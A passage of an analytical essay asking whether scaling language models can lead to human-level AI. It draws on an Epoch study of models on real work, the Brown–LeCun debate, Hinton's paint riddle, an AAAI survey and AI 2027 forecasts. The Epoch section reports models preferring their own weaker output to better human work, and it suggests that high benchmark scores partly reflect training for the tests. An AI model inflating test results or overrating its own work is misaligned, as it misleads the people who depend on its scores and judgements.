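Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred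 their own output to better work by people.

The 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores is what we would expect if Sutskever is right that high scores come partly from training for the tests. The models' preference for their own weaker work is a problem for any system that improves by generating candidates and choosing among them. Neither finding shows that predicting tokens is the cause. Epoch's staff also set the standard and graded the work, so another employer might have been easier to satisfy.

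These findings are in tension with the mathematical results of 2026. The critics could say that success in mathematics depends more on search than judgement, because a checker can test each idea. Defenders could reply that a new proof is an invention by any ordinary standard.

### The case for the defence

Adam Brown of Google DeepMind also gave the general defence of language models in his 2025 debate with LeCun. According to The Decoder, he compared next-token prediction with biological evolution, which produced brains by following a simple rule, that organisms which leave more offspring become more common. Training also follows a simple rule, to reduce prediction error, and Brown argued that this simplicity doesn't limit what training can produce. He pointed out that models were solving Mathematical Olympiad problems that had not been in their training data, and he saw no sign that progress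 was levelling off.

The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a next-token predictor must be shallow because its objective is. It doesn't show that next-token prediction leads to human-level intelligence. Most lineages never evolved anything like a human brain, and evolution tested organisms in the physical world, whereas LeCun says language models lack contact with it. Brown was right about the next year of progress, at least in mathematics, though not all of it came from scale.

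Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, argues that good prediction requires understanding. In a 2023 interview with *60 Minutes*, he described giving GPT-4 a riddle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms. Yellow paint would fade to white within a year, and the owner wanted all the rooms white in two years' time. GPT-4 advised painting the blue rooms white and leaving the yellow ones alone. Hinton argued that nobody can reliably predict the end of such a passage without working out what it means.

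Hinton's argument is convincing for perfect prediction, but the taxi study showed that a network can predict very well with an incoherent map. The argument therefore shows that training pushes a model towards understanding, but not how far the model gets.

In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. About two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics. They chose to take part, so they may not be typical of AI researchers. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" included reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which had become prominent only a few months earlier. The result is best read as majority support for the scaling reading of "dead end" in early 2025. It does not show whether respondents thought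 language models could still be a component of human-level AI.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

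Epoch found weaknesses in the skills that an automated researcher would need, which is a reason to doubt the forecast. But the forecast could still come true if the critics are right about architecture. Language models good enough to do AI research could look for the world model, the learning algorithm or the symbolic system that the critics say is missing. If they found it, scaled-up language models would have led to human-level AI, even if the system that reached it was not one of them.
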